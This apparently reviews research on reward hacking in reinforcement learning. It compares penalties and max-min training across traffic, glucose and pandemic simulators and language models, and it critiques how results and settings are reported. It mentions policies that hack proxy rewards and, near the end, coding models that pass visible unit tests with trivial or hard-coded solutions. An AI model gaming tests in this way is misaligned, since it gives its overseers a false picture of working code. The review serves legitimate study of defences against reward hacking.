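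The standard deviations don't match either. At a coefficient of about 0.0002 on traffic, Laidlaw and colleagues report 290 across seeds, and Liu and colleagues report about 1. The smaller figure is very unlikely to include variation between training runs, because Liu and colleagues scored −689, −1,109 and −673 at coefficients of 0.000191, 0.000183 and 0.000173, and such small changes in the coefficient are unlikely to cause such large jumps. Their list of training settings gives a single random seed, so the five seeds may have varied only the evaluation.

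Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use a scale on which the base policy scores 0 and training on the true reward scores 1. This makes results from the simulators easy to plot together, but the same policy scores higher when the base policy is weaker. On traffic, a policy with a true reward of −1,500 would score 0.58 against a base policy at −2,280 and 0.86 against one at −5,000.

They also clip their results to between −1 and 1, and medians, means and clipped means treat failures differently. Suppose two training runs score 0.84 on this scale and the third hacks the proxy and scores −40.8, as an unrestrained traffic policy would. The median is 0.84 and the mean is −13. Clipping each run before averaging gives 0.23. All three summarize the same runs accurately, but they would give a designer very different ideas of the risk.

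The worst-case return measures something else altogether. Liu and colleagues consider every reward whose correlation with the proxy is r, and standardize each so that it has mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy. They then score a policy by the reward that is worst for it:

worst-case return = r · G − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − G²)

G is the policy's proxy gain in standard deviations, and χ² is its occupancy divergence from the base policy. Max-min training maximizes the worst-case return. With r at 0.6, G at 0.45 and χ² at 0.25, that return is 0.27 − 0.17, or about 0.10, so the policy improves by at least that much under every reward in the set. The bound that Laidlaw and colleagues proved gives 0.083 for the same numbers, so the new bound is slightly tighter.

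On the traffic simulator, the ranking by worst-case return is nearly the reverse of the ranking by true reward. The table includes ORPO\*, which is ORPO with more discriminator training, and a linear version of max-min training, which assumes the reward is a weighted sum of known features such as speed and headway.

| Method | True reward | Worst-case return |
|---|---|---|
| ORPO | −666 | −19,600 |
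| Linear max-min | −675 | −11,900 |
| Max-min | −750 | −268 |
| ORPO\* | −799 | −13,500 |

A worst-case return of −19,600 means that some reward in the set would put the policy 19,600 standard deviations below the base policy. Such a reward has to penalize behaviour that the base policy rarely shows extremely heavily, and few designers would see it as a goal they might have had. But the score also excludes runs that enter state-action pairs the base policy never visits, because the possible harm there is unlimited. A designer confident that commute time is the goal would choose ORPO from this table, while one with little idea of the true reward might choose max-min training.

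An advantage of max-min training is that Liu and colleagues chose r by worst-case return, without looking at the true reward. On glucose, this gave a true reward of −48.2, while choosing r by true reward would have given −33.3. Comparing −48.2 with the −49.7 that they report for ORPO therefore understates how well max-min training can do when both methods use the true reward to choose their settings.

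But the selection rule is flawed. It calculates each policy's worst-case return using the same r that the policy was trained with, and a higher r allows fewer harmful rewards. At r = 1, the formula reduces to the proxy gain alone, so if the search had included r = 1, the rule could have selected a policy that hacks the proxy. Liu and colleagues stopped at 0.9, the value the rule selected for glucose.

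Their pandemic comparison has the opposite bias. They report a true reward of −12.84 for ORPO, below the base policy and well below max-min training at −11.01. In their appendix, they report results for ORPO with nine other coefficients, and all nine did better, with scores between −12.49 and −11.45. Max-min training beats the ORPO score of −12.84 by 1.83, but it beats the best of these nine by only 0.44.

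### From simulators to language models

The simulators' ranking of action and occupancy penalties cannot apply to a chatbot trained on single responses, because the two penalties are equal there. The choice between KL and chi-squared still arises. In the language-model experiments of Laidlaw and colleagues, chi-squared beat the base policy at five coefficients from 0.0008 to 0.08, while KL did so only at 0.025 and 0.08. A designer who has to guess the coefficient would be safer with chi-squared on this task, but chi-squared had no such advantage on traffic.

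Liu and colleagues also ran their comparison on the language-model task, where they added a reward ensemble, a remedy that the simulators cannot test. They trained five small reward models that differed only in their random seeds and used the average score as the proxy. A larger reward model stood for the true reward. By its scores, the ensemble reached 16.12, compared with 15.97 for the base policy, 16.32 for max-min training and 16.51 for ORPO. As on traffic, ORPO had the higher true reward and max-min training had the better worst-case return.

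Language models increasingly work as agents that use tools over many turns, a setting that resembles the simulators more than single responses do. Laidlaw and colleagues expect action and occupancy penalties to diverge in that setting, but whether they do depends on how the state is defined. If the state is the whole transcript, including tool outputs, the two KL penalties still coincide up to a constant factor, as they do for single responses. Their proof for language models assumes a predictable environment, but the result also holds with unpredictable tools, because the probabilities of the tools' outputs are the same under both policies and cancel from the ratio of the policies' transcript probabilities.

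An occupancy penalty would therefore add something new only if it compared data coarser than transcripts, such as the files on the agent's computer, since many sequences of commands can leave the same files behind. Before training a discriminator on such data, the designer would have to choose which parts of the environment matter. The simulators' designers have already made that choice for anyone who uses the suite.

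Chi-squared divergence grows much faster than KL divergence on long transcripts because it compounds across turns, while KL adds. If each turn has a chi-squared divergence of 0.02 whatever came before, the divergence between whole transcripts after n turns is 1.02ⁿ − 1, which is 1.7 after 50 turns and about 20,000 after 500. The KL divergence rises only from roughly 0.5 to 5. A chi-squared coefficient that suits short conversations could therefore keep a long-running agent from moving almost at all from its reference policy.

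Coding offers a natural pair of rewards for testing these ideas. Liu and colleagues cite work by Bowen Baker and colleagues from 2025 on language models that pass unit tests with trivial or hard-coded solutions. Passing the visible tests can serve as the proxy, and passing a larger hidden set as the true reward. The remedies would need different things from the designer:

- An action penalty needs only the base model's probabilities.
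- PBRR needs comparisons between finished attempts, which hidden tests or human reviewers could supply.
- A reward ensemble needs rewards that make different mistakes, so running the same visible tests five times would not help.
- Max-min training needs an estimate of r.

For max-min training, Liu and colleagues suggest scoring a sample of the base policy's behaviour with both rewards and calculating a confidence interval for r, the correlation between them. Suppose a base model makes 100 attempts, of which 40 pass both sets of tests, 5 pass only the visible tests and 55 fail both. Then r is 0.90, with an approximate 95% interval from 0.86 to 0.93.

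That estimate would be easy to obtain but could mislead. If the base model never hard-codes an answer, the correlation across its attempts would be just as high no matter how inaccurately the visible tests score hard-coded answers. The pandemic simulator appears to have the same problem, since its two rewards agree almost perfectly until an agent starts imposing early lockdowns.
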